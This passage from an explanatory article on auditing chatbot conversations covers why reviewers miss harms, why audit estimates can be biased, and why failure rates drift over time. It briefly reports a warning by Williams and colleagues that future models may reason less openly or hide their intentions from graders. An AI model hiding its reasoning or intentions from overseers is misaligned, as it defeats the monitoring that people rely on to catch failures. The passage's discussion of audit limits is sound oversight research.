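Even with unlimited time, reviewers can't detect harm that leaves no trace in the transcript. They may not know whether a user followed bad medical advice, or whether months of friendly conversations have made someone dependent on the chatbot. They can also miss a subtle error, just as the user did. If reviewers recognise only half of all unreported failures, the audit will estimate half the true number, and a larger sample will make the estimate more precise without correcting it. Deception is a particular problem because a grader may have to read the model's written reasoning to detect it. Williams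 and colleagues warn that future models may reason less openly or learn to hide their intentions.

Finally, an audit measures a period that has already ended. Williams and colleagues tracked misbehaviour week by week and found that a typical category's rate varied more while a single model was in use than from one model to the next. Changes to ChatGPT's instructions may have caused some of this variation, and people also ask for different things at different times of year. A company that wants to know its current failure rate therefore has to keep sampling, as Pinterest does every day.
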